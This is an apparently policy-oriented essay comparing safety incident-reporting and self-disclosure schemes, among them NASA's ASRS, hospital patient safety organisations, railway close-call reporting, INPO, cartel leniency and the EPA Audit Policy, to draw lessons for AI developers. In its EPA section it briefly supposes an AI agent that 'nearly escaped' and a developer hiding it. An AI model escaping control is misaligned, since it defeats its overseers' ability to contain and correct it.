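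This differs from Kaplow and Shavell's model, where a person who confesses is certain to receive a reduced penalty. A pilot who reports faces no penalty unless the FAA catches him some other way. The report is closer to insurance, and it is worth having because the FAA might find out from radar, controllers or the other pilot. Since 1979 his co-pilot's report has not protected him, so each of them has a reason to file.

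Insurance against punishment can't be the only reason people reported. ASRS staff examined about 3,300 enquiries that the FAA had made in 1978 and found matching reports for only 175. ASRS was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year at the time, so most people who reported were probably never in much danger of punishment. Some may have filed just in case, while others wanted a hazard fixed.

It also helps that reports come from individuals. A mechanic can write to NASA without asking her employer's lawyers, and she is unlikely to be giving away trade secrets. Aviation organisations worried about companies' reputations, and before backing the system they got the FAA to agree that the database would not name airlines or aircraft models.

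All of this depends on NASA keeping its promise of confidentiality. The FAA states that there has been no breach since NASA took over handling the reports. The promise is easier to keep in aviation than it would be among a handful of AI developers, because thousands of crews fly similar routes and a report without names is hard to trace to any one of them.

### What the number of reports shows

Reporting has grown substantially. The figure for the late 1970s comes from Eisenbraun, the 1997 figure from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and the rest from NASA's briefing.

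| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 a year |
| 1997 | About 32,000 |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

In April 2026 NASA put the usual number at more than 10,000 a month, although the latest month it listed, February, brought 8,846.

These figures don't show how often people make mistakes. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the pandemic, when there were far fewer flights. Several people may also report the same event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in a separate scheme for charter operators.

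The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. If pilots make 1,000 errors one year and report 10% of them, they file 100 reports. If they make 800 errors the next year and report 20%, they file 160. Reports would have risen by 60% even though flying had become safer.

Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of the reports in the system's first years, but only about 3% in both March 1996 and February 2026. They can't have improved enough at their jobs to explain that drop. One possible reason is the compromise of 1979, after which a controller's report no longer protected the pilot or colleague involved. Another is that the government fired about three-quarters of controllers after a strike in 1981.

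The number of reports is an ambiguous measure, so people can see either a rise or a fall as good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed a surge of reports in 2023. The Air Charter Safety Foundation saw a fall in its own reports in 2025 as a sign that safety measures were working, though it said it would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

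The FAA once got this badly wrong with a different set of data, its own count of near collisions. Moore (1987) writes in *Aviation Safety* that after the 1981 strike the agency often cited a fall in these reports as evidence that flying was at least as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the original reports and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA later raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589. Near collisions had been rising steadily since the strike.

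### Has it made flying safer?

The best evidence comes from individual hazards that were fixed after someone reported them. In one early case described by Eisenbraun, a pilot was approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night with permission to descend to 3,500 feet. The controller then sent him towards high ground. He had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this hazard. Much the same kind of misunderstanding had killed the people on Flight 514, but this time NASA passed the warning to the FAA, which changed its procedures.

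Many fixes are smaller. In 2023 an alert led Los Angeles airport to plan a bigger, fresher painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. But NASA runs ASRS, so it isn't a neutral judge, and it doesn't say how much the reports influenced that rule.

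NASA's alerts give some idea of how often a report leads to action. In the first quarter, NASA sent out 130 alerts and received responses about 108, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action. It has now issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it issued 36, or roughly one for every 250 reports it received. The other reports may still help researchers looking for patterns, but that benefit is hard to measure.

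In 1979, Bond said that the FAA's regional directors all thought they had learned nothing significant from ASRS. He was trying to cut back the immunity at the time, but even ASRS's own advisory committee admitted that year that the system had not yet caused significant organisational changes in aviation.

Nobody can say how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning equipment have also improved. In 1996 NASA wrote that ASRS had saved lives "without any doubt". By the programme's fiftieth anniversary, NASA was more careful and called the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Cases like Las Vegas make it reasonable to believe that ASRS has prevented some accidents, but the evidence doesn't show whether it has prevented a few or many.

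### Protection from the employer

The ASRS waiver covers penalties from the FAA. It doesn't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot whose mistake it discovers for itself.

In its 1974 programme, United dealt with that problem by promising not to punish pilots for what they reported. The modern version is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and agrees on a response, which is often extra training rather than punishment. Controllers have a similar programme. Reports from both programmes can also go to ASRS, so a lesson need not stay inside one company, as United's did.

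Many airlines also analyse recordings from their aircraft to look for unusual flying. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that they often give crews an incentive to write a report when this analysis flags something. The pilot can explain why the aircraft did what the recording shows. The recordings also make it riskier for pilots not to report, because the airline may already know what happened.

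### The collision near Washington in 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (NTSB, 2026). All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

Investigators soon found that helicopters and airliners had been coming close to each other there for years. They counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between the two from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial flights (KBIA, 2025). In 85 of those events, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

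The first estimates came from a programme that pools safety data from airlines and the government, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). Later estimates conflicted with them, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had no doubt that the FAA should have noticed. She told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the agency "could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. When Congress approved ten more daily flights at the airport in 2024, lawmakers apparently didn't know about the near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

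In its final findings, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, for failing to review its routes and the available data regularly, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce collision risk. FedScoop reports that the NTSB also criticised poor information sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department.

It was the FAA's job to pick out the 85 very close encounters from more than 15,000, though the danger is easier to see in hindsight. The FAA would still have had to do this if pilots had been given more immunity. NASA could not have moved the helicopter route either. According to its briefing, ASRS has no direct authority to correct safety problems and has to rely on others to do it. NASA's independence makes pilots willing to confide in it, but also leaves the FAA to fix the problems they report, and the FAA had been slow to act on warnings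 before Flight 514 as well.

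## Has it worked in hospitals, railways and nuclear power?

American railways copied aviation's reporting system almost exactly. Hospitals got a different kind of protection, against lawsuits, and nuclear operators built a private system that relies on peer pressure and insurance. The hospital and nuclear systems are closer to what AI would need in one respect, because they depend on organisations as well as individuals to report.

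*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine industries, including hospitals, railways and nuclear power. According to the paper, a single reporting system rarely succeeds at both teaching lessons and punishing companies, and regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make their own work look bad.

### A privilege for hospitals

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, called for a national system for reporting medical errors. Hospitals feared that a frank account of a mistake would be used against them in court. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which gave such accounts an evidentiary privilege, so lawyers can't demand them or use them as evidence.

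Suppose a nurse sets a pump to give ten times the right dose of a painkiller, and a colleague notices before it starts. The hospital sends a written account of what went wrong to a patient safety organisation, a private firm or public body it has chosen to study such events. The organisation looks for a cause, perhaps a confusing keypad, and advises the hospital and its other members. If the same mistake harms a patient a month later, her lawyer generally can't obtain the first account but can still get her medical record, which the Act doesn't protect.

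The Act keeps the account out of court but doesn't reduce any penalty. If the patient can prove her case from other evidence, a hospital that reported pays the same damages as one that didn't.

In a survey by the health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals said they worked with a patient safety organisation (HHS OIG, *Patient Safety Organizations*, 2019). Of those, 83% called the legal protection a very important reason for doing so, and 80% said the organisation's advice had helped to prevent harm. The hospitals were judging a programme they had chosen to join, so the 80% figure is better evidence that they were satisfied than that care became safer.

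### How courts narrowed the privilege

About half the states already require hospitals to report certain kinds of serious harm. If a hospital could make any document secret by sending it to a patient safety organisation, it could hide the reports that state law requires.

State courts have disagreed about where the privilege stops. HHS OIG says that an Illinois appeals court protected a pharmacy's incident reports in 2012. Kentucky's Supreme Court then held in 2014 that the Act doesn't cover reports created to comply with state law, and Florida's reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to hear either case. In a separate 2016 case, the Kentucky court confirmed that the privilege covers documents a hospital produces solely for a patient safety organisation. HHS issued similar guidance that year.

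A hospital therefore has to know what a document is for before anyone writes it, and if it guesses wrong, a plaintiff could obtain the document. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that some hospitals still stay out of the programme because they doubt that the privilege will protect their documents. Some said state inspectors had asked for documents that the hospitals believed the Act protected. Patient advocates worried instead that a hospital might report an event just to keep the details from the family.

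The Act was also supposed to produce national lessons through a network of databases that pools de-identified reports. Only three patient safety organisations contributed in 2022, sending about 200,000 reports, while one organisation told the inspectors that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Many organisations use a different data format and see little benefit in converting their reports. Some hospitals also fear that the health department would use the data to punish them, even though a contractor removes identifying details before the department sees the data. HHS OIG concluded that after 20 years the programme had helped individual hospitals and regions but had "fallen short" nationally.

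### How much harm do hospitals notice?

A privilege can protect only what a hospital has noticed and written down. The inspector general ran two studies, on patients treated ten years apart, to measure how much harm hospitals notice and record. In each, reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, to find harm caused by their care. They then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked it up.

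The first study looked at patients discharged in October 2008. According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harmful events. Staff hadn't considered 61% of the events reportable. They usually reported events like the other 25%, but hadn't reported these.

The follow-up covered 770 patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harmful events. Hospitals gave answers about 266 of these events and had captured 94 of them, or roughly 35%, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49%, and that the inspectors couldn't tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured.

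The first study's figure of 14% counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the second study also counted events found by other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect better searching or broader counting rather than a greater willingness to admit mistakes.

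*Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the reasons staff gave for the missed events, and fear of lawsuits doesn't feature much among them. In 46% of cases staff didn't regard the event as harm, often because it was a known complication or side effect. In 20% it was hard to tell apart from the patient's illness, and in about a sixth the hospital didn't normally record that kind of event. Staff agreed that they should have captured 8%. People may be reluctant to tell a government inspector that they kept quiet out of fear, and fear may have encouraged hospitals to define harm narrowly. But a stronger privilege would not help much with an event that nobody thought of as harm.

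Legal duties to report did not work well either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and they reported five. They reported one of the eight that state law covered, and two of the seven they did not report had contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals risked losing Medicare payments if they failed to report certain infections, but they reported four of nine. Some had misread the rules. These are small numbers, but the first study found the same pattern.

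Hospitals often took no action on the events they captured. Of 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and changed something after 11. Among Medicare patients in hospital, 27% suffered harm in 2008, the year patient safety organisations began work, and 25% in 2018. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the Act, but any effect on it nationally was too small to stand out.

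### Denmark's duty to report

Under a Danish law in force since January 2004, hospital staff must report harm and near misses to a national system. In return, their employer, the health authorities and the courts may not punish them because of the report. The authorities can still act on other evidence, and the patient can still complain.

Danish patients can also claim compensation from a public scheme, usually without proving that anyone was at fault. A candid report is therefore less risky for a Danish hospital than for an American one, regardless of whether the report is legally privileged.

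Reports in Denmark rose from several thousand in the first year to well over 100,000 a year a decade later. Part of the rise came from extending the law to care outside hospitals and letting patients and relatives report. The figures are good evidence that a duty to report can coexist with protection for those who do, but, like aviation's figures, they can't show whether care became safer.

### Close calls on the railways

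American railways started with worse conditions for honest reporting than airlines did. Managers traditionally punished workers for breaking safety rules, and a 1908 law gave each side a reason to blame the other. Under that law, an injured railway worker must prove that the company was negligent to get compensation, and the amount depends on how much each side was to blame.

In 2003 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, began work on a Confidential Close Call Reporting System modelled on aviation's. "Close call" is the industry's name for a near miss, though the system also takes reports of unsafe conditions and minor violations. Managers, unions and the FRA took two years to negotiate a model agreement. Four railways ran five-year pilots: Union Pacific around North Platte, Nebraska, from 2007, Canadian Pacific around Chicago from 2008, New Jersey Transit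 from 2009 and Amtrak from 2011.

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens when a driver takes her train through a switch that is set the wrong way and damages the switch. She tells her managers promptly and sends a confidential report to NASA, which took over as custodian from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. NASA removes identifying details from the report, as it does with pilots' reports, and passes it to a team of managers, union members and a Federal Railroad Administration inspector. The team works out why the mistake happened and proposes a fix, and senior managers decide whether to pay for it.

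If the event falls within the agreement, the railway doesn't discipline the driver. Federal rules would normally require the railway to take away her licence for some violations, so the FRA waives those rules. It also agrees not to penalise the railway for events that its workers report. The agreement therefore protects the driver from her own employer, which a pilot's report to NASA doesn't do.

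### Did the railways become safer?

Ranney and colleagues compared accident records, staff surveys and interviews from the beginning, middle and end of each pilot. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three of the four sites, although not all of these falls were statistically significant. Injuries fell at one site, and workers' views of the safety culture improved at all four. Disciplinary hearings became less common at two sites, but this is partly to be expected because the scheme waives discipline.

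This is some of the best evidence for any reporting system, because the evaluators measured accidents as well as reports, but it is still far from conclusive. The railways had volunteered, and other changes during those years could have reduced derailments. The 30% fall at one site came from periods when workers were using the system heavily. The reports may have prevented derailments, or managers may have been paying more attention to safety in general at those times.

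A later evaluation was less encouraging. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others only in some cases, and they couldn't rule out other causes. Of 232 fixes that railways had made, about 44% were administrative, such as a memo or a new procedure, and 27% were signs and other warnings. Only 16% were engineering changes, which don't depend on a driver staying alert and remembering instructions.

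Multer and colleagues also found that confidentiality was a weak point at smaller railways. A driver with only a dozen colleagues may be easy to identify even after NASA has removed her name.

### Which railways stayed out?

In August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 American railways took part in the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) close call reporting system, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Both freight companies from the pilots, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, had left by the time Ranney and colleagues evaluated the system in 2019, and the eight remaining members all ran passenger trains. The evaluation doesn't attribute the departures to one cause, but it stresses that a scheme lasts only if managers, unions and the FRA keep agreeing on which events earn protection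 from discipline.

In February 2023 a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, under government pressure, all the largest freight railways promised to join the federal system for reporting close calls confidentially.

Progress since then has been slow. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at one of these companies, covering drivers and conductors at just three terminals. The trial was due to last 12 months, the same length as earlier safety schemes that the company had started and then dropped. Workers doubted that the promised confidentiality and protection would hold, and many reports had too little detail to be much use. One terminal's team found that some official terminology was out of date and corrected it locally. The team thought other terminals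 probably had the same problem, but didn't propose correcting it there.

### Nuclear power's private club

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut off emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached them. In March 1979 a relief valve also stuck open on one of the manufacturer's reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

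The companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and all of them joined. When a pump fails in an unusual way, the plant sends INPO an account. INPO's staff look for similar failures elsewhere and send the lessons to every member, on the understanding that they stay within the industry. Plants must also report serious events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes the reports. INPO's confidentiality therefore matters most for smaller events and franker analysis.

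The law gives INPO's reports some protection. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold copies from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. But INPO doesn't offer members a reduced fine or a waiver in return for reporting. It relies mainly on three kinds of pressure:

- **Inspection by peers.** Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from rival companies' plants visits each site and checks, among other things, whether it has acted on earlier lessons. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and tells chief executives privately how the plants compare.
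- **Insurance.** The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
- **Shared liability.** If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every reactor operator in the country contribute, up to more than $100 million per reactor.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. A nuclear operator that hides a fault puts its competitors' money at risk, and probably the whole industry's future, so those competitors have good reason to care what it tells them.

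Peer pressure worked slowly at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had privately criticised its management for years before the NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning letter, and its two most senior executives soon left. INPO's private criticism seems to have needed the backing of a public regulator.

American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and nobody has separated the two effects.

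Plants didn't always act on shared reports. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck 25 years earlier, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. An NRC review concluded that the plant, the NRC and the wider industry had all failed to follow up properly on earlier leaks of this kind.

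### Protection or pressure?

| System | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the reporter gets | What happens to those who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2005 Act | Hospitals and other care providers | A patient safety organisation they choose | Privilege in court | Nothing under the Act; separate reporting duties often go unmet |
| Denmark | Health workers, and later patients | A national system | No punishment because of the report | Health workers break a legal duty |
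| US railways | Individual workers | NASA, then a joint review team | No discipline for events in the agreement | Normal discipline if managers find out |
| US nuclear power | Companies that run reactors | INPO | Confidentiality within the industry | Risk of a worse grade, dearer insurance and angry peers |

Legal protection is the main reason individuals report. A driver who has damaged a switch has little other reason to write to NASA about it, and the railways' waivers make it safe for her to do so. If the system caused the fall in derailments, managers must also have been willing to fix the problems drivers described.

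Protection has done less to change how organisations behave. The privilege helped to persuade hospitals to join the American programme, but they still missed most harm and shared little of what they knew nationally. The big freight railways could have joined the close-call system for years, but promised to do so only after the East Palestine derailment. Every nuclear operator took part in its industry's scheme, despite having little legal protection, because a company that stayed out would have lost its insurance and its standing with the rest of the industry.

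This kind of pressure may work less well in AI than in nuclear power, though. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so a plant that told the others about a faulty pump didn't lose customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and they don't have to pay for one another's accidents.

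## Do companies report themselves when the penalty is reduced?

Evidence on whether companies report themselves is more relevant to AI than evidence about pilots and train drivers, because an AI company usually decides what outsiders learn about a near miss. An engineer at an AI developer could write to a regulator, just as a pilot can write to NASA without asking his airline, but her employer holds the logs and controls the fix.

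Under American law, a member of a price-fixing cartel, a polluter, or a company whose staff have committed a crime can reduce its penalty by confessing. A company that shares information about cyberattacks also gets legal protection for sharing it. These schemes mostly deal with broken laws rather than near misses, and the best evidence that they work comes from settings where companies that stayed silent had good reason to fear being caught.

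### Cartels and the race to confess

In a cartel, competing companies secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or share out customers. The US Justice Department has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978. At first, prosecutors decided each case as they saw fit, and only about one company a year applied.

In August 1993 the department rewrote the policy. The first company to confess before an investigation began would get immunity automatically, and so would any of its staff who admitted their part. Once an investigation had begun, the first company to come forward could still get immunity if prosecutors didn't yet have a strong case. It had to stop taking part, cooperate fully and repay its victims where possible, and it couldn't be the clear ringleader. Since 2022 it has also had to report promptly after discovering the cartel, much as a player claiming a fair catch had to dig in his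 heel "at once". Officials said applications rose to more than one a month after 1993.

Only one company can win immunity, so the policy creates a race to confess. Suppose two companies, A and B, have fixed the price of cement. Each faces a fine of 100 if convicted, and prosecutors have a 10% chance of uncovering the cartel without help. If neither company confessed, each would pay 10 on average.

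Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will confess. The expected cost of silence for A is 40% of 100, plus 10% of 100 in the remaining 60% of cases, which comes to 46. Confessing first costs A only its profits from the cartel. B can do the same calculation, so the more each company fears that the other will confess, the more reason it has to confess first.

In the 1990s, the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's fixed the commissions they charged sellers. Prosecutors had been looking into the art market since 1997 when, in early 2000, Christie's handed over documents from its former chief executive and got immunity. Sotheby's paid a $45 million fine, and its former chairman, Alfred Taubman, went to prison.

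But immunity from prosecution didn't protect Christie's from private lawsuits. Customers sued both auction houses, and each agreed to pay $256 million. Congress partly fixed this in 2004. Victims of a cartel can normally recover three times their losses, but they can now recover only their actual losses from a company that has won leniency and helps them with their case. In Kaplow and Shavell's model a single authority sets every penalty, whereas reducing the damages that courts award in these lawsuits took an act of Congress.

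### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

Nobody can count secret cartels, so a rise in confessions could mean that leniency works or just that there are more cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem by looking at how the number of cartels discovered changes over time. If leniency helps prosecutors find cartels, discoveries should jump when the policy starts. If it also deters companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer cartels to find.

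Miller found this pattern in the complete set of cartel charges that the department filed from 1985 to 2005. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that leniency had lowered the cartel formation rate by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%.

A simplified example shows how those two figures combine. If there are 100 cartels and prosecutors find ten a year, a 62% improvement in detection raises that to about 16. If the number of cartels also falls by 59%, to 41, prosecutors with the same improved detection rate find only about seven a year. Someone who saw only the fall from ten to seven might conclude that prosecutors had got worse at finding cartels.

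The estimate relies on Miller's model of how cartels behave. Discoveries could also have fallen because the remaining cartels got better at hiding. American penalties for price-fixing also became harsher over the same years. The economist Steffen Brenner found no sign that the European Union's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder. It promised immunity less firmly than the American one, and his data ended in 2003, soon after the EU revised the programme.

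Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels, since the researchers can see every one. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009), volunteers acted as competing companies. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but it also made the surviving ones more stable. Players reported cartels consistently only when they earned a reward for it. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to pay the first company or manager to bring hard evidence of an undetected cartel.

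On balance, it is likely that the American policy deterred some cartels as well as exposing them, though 59% is a rough figure.

### Who would an AI developer be racing?

A cartel has at least two members, and each can expose the others, but only one company may know that its practice network was connected to the internet all weekend. Without a company B that could report first, the expected cost of silence in the cement example falls from 46 back to 10, and the offer of immunity gives a company much less reason to report itself.

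Some near misses have outside witnesses, such as a contractor that ran the test or a cloud provider that noticed the traffic. But a contractor doesn't want to lose its client, and it usually hasn't done anything wrong itself, so it has no penalty to reduce by reporting first.

Employees are a more promising source of pressure. Since 1994 the Justice Department has offered leniency to individuals who confess to price-fixing, so a company may need to confess before its own sales manager does, as well as before its rivals. An AI developer could face similar pressure if its engineers could safely report near misses on their own. But a nervous company might then tell fewer engineers what had happened, which would make it harder to learn from the near miss.

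### Polluters and the Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a policy that is closer to the AI case, because often only the polluter knows about its violation. Cases such as the Coors brewery's, where a company's own review led to heavy fines, prompted calls to protect companies that audit themselves, and several states passed laws to do so. The EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000.

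To get the full benefit, a company must find the violation through a systematic audit or similar internal system, not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must tell the EPA within 21 days, before an inspector or member of the public is likely to have found the problem. Stafford notes in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that the company must also correct the violation within 60 days. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

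An EPA fine has two parts. One takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes it for the seriousness of the violation. The Audit Policy removes only the punishment. Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by putting off a repair, and the EPA would normally add $200,000 as punishment:

| What the factory does | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Finds the violation in an audit and reports it | $50,000 |
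| Finds it by chance and reports it (75% off the punishment) | $100,000 |
| Says nothing, and the EPA finds out | $250,000 |
| Says nothing, and the EPA doesn't find out | Nothing |

The difference between the first two rows rewards the factory for looking for violations, which is what Pfaff and Sanchirico wanted penalties to do. Taking back the savings also answers much of Kaplow and Shavell's objection to full amnesty, because a company can't profit by breaking the rule and then confessing if it has to hand over what it gained.

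But the table also shows the discount's limits. A factory that thinks it has a 5% chance of getting caught expects silence to cost 5% of $250,000, or $12,500, while reporting costs $50,000. With these invented figures, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of getting caught exceeds 20%, even though the EPA has waived the entire punishment.

The policy also leaves some legal risk. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for metal finishers, points out that the policy is a statement of how the EPA intends to act, not a law. It can't stop a private citizen from suing.

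### What makes polluters report?

Jodi Short, a law professor, and Michael Toffel, a business professor, studied which facilities used the Audit Policy. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that a facility was more likely to report itself if regulators had recently inspected it or taken other enforcement action against it. Facilities were also more likely to report themselves where they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

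These results suggest that the threat of inspection and the reduced penalty both matter. A recent inspection reminds managers that they could be caught, while immunity reduces the penalty for confessing. But regulators don't choose factories at random, and may visit the ones most likely to have violations. Those factories would have more to report even if the inspection had no effect on their managers.

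A 2006 study by other researchers, however, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy. Short and Toffel's result fits the theory better, and the arithmetic above also supports it, but the evidence for it isn't overwhelming.

Companies also seem to report mostly minor problems. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically less serious, and many were failures to file paperwork.

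That may partly reflect how much harder it is to look for pollution than to notice a missing form. Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points at its Texas plants for leaks, then organise and analyse at least 4 million measurements. Companies may also have judged, as Pfaff and Sanchirico's earlier theory predicted, that a serious violation was safer to fix quietly. An AI safe harbour could have the same problem if developers used it to report mislabelled test files but kept quiet about an agent that had nearly escaped.

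### Did those who confessed behave better afterwards?

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether companies that report their own violations are policing themselves or just trying to look good. It found that regulators inspected facilities less after a voluntary disclosure. On average, those facilities went on to comply better with the rules, so the regulators' trust seemed justified.

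This is reassuring, given Pfaff and Sanchirico's worry that a company might report something minor to keep inspectors away from something worse. But it doesn't show that reporting caused the improvement, because a company that has just hired a good environmental manager may both report more and pollute less.

In a study of plants covered by the Clean Air Act, Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep a commitment to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants were less likely to keep it if they had poor records or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment.

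This is in some tension with the finding that enforcement leads companies to confess. A threat may get a company to confess without persuading it to change. Regular inspection seems more useful than a single threatening letter because it continues after the company has made its promise.

The results also vary by industry. A study partly funded by the EPA found that chemical plants that used the Audit Policy had similar emissions trends afterwards to those that didn't. Formal enforcement was the best predictor of lower emissions.

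### The Justice Department's guarantee

The Justice Department makes a similar offer to companies whose staff have committed other crimes, such as bribery or fraud. In May 2025 its Criminal Division guaranteed that it would not charge a company that reported itself and met the division's conditions. Previously this had been only a presumption. On 10 March 2026 the department extended the policy to all corporate crime except certain antitrust violations, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026). Those violations are excluded because cartels have their own leniency policy.

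If a company reports the misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problems promptly, the department issues a "declination", a decision not to prosecute. Davis Polk, a law firm, explains that the company pays no penalty and doesn't have to accept an outside monitor. It must still hand over its profits from the crime and compensate the victims, and the department publishes the decision.

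The guarantee doesn't apply if there are aggravating circumstances, such as an especially serious or widespread crime or a previous offence by the company. Prosecutors can still choose not to charge such a company.

The department also defines a voluntary report narrowly. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says the company must come forward promptly and in good faith, with an exception for cases involving whistleblowers. Under the 2025 version, a company could still qualify after an employee went to the department first, if it reported within 120 days of the employee's internal complaint. Once an employee has complained, the company has to assume that she may also go to the government, which gives it a reason to report quickly. A near miss at a single AI developer otherwise lacks this pressure.

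Companies that narrowly fail to qualify can get a smaller reduction. The department calls these cases "near misses", a term unrelated to near misses in safety. The 2026 policy made this reduction less generous, according to Mondaq. Under the policy, a report to another agency may also sometimes count as a report to the department. That would matter to an AI developer, which might tell a safety regulator about a problem without thinking of prosecutors.

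In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual. Staff at its Indian subsidiary had paid about $1.5 million in bribes to officials at state-owned banks, who sent customers to the company in return. Liberty Mutual gave up roughly $4.7 million in profits and paid no fine. It had reported the bribes in March 2024, more than a year before the department offered a guarantee, so the earlier presumption was apparently enough to persuade it to report.

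One case can't show whether the guarantee will bring in more reports, and nobody knows how many companies have found similar bribes and kept quiet. The offer for confessing also improved at a time when companies that had paid bribes abroad may have had less to fear from keeping quiet. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the law against bribing foreign officials, and the department resumed them that June with narrower priorities.

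### Sharing cyber threats under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes legal obstacles to sharing information about cyber threats but doesn't punish companies that stay silent. If a bank finds a fake login page that criminals are using to steal its customers' passwords, it can send the page's address to the government or to other banks, which can then block it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the protections the bank gets in return. Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the address in the way the Act allows. Sharing the address with competitors doesn't break antitrust law, and the public can't obtain it through federal or state public-records requests. The Act also limits how regulators can use the information against the bank.

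The Act doesn't excuse the bank for poor security. If criminals got in because the bank had ignored a warning, customers can still sue over the break-in. The bank can tell others about the fake page without admitting that it did anything wrong, so sharing that information is much easier than confessing to a near miss.

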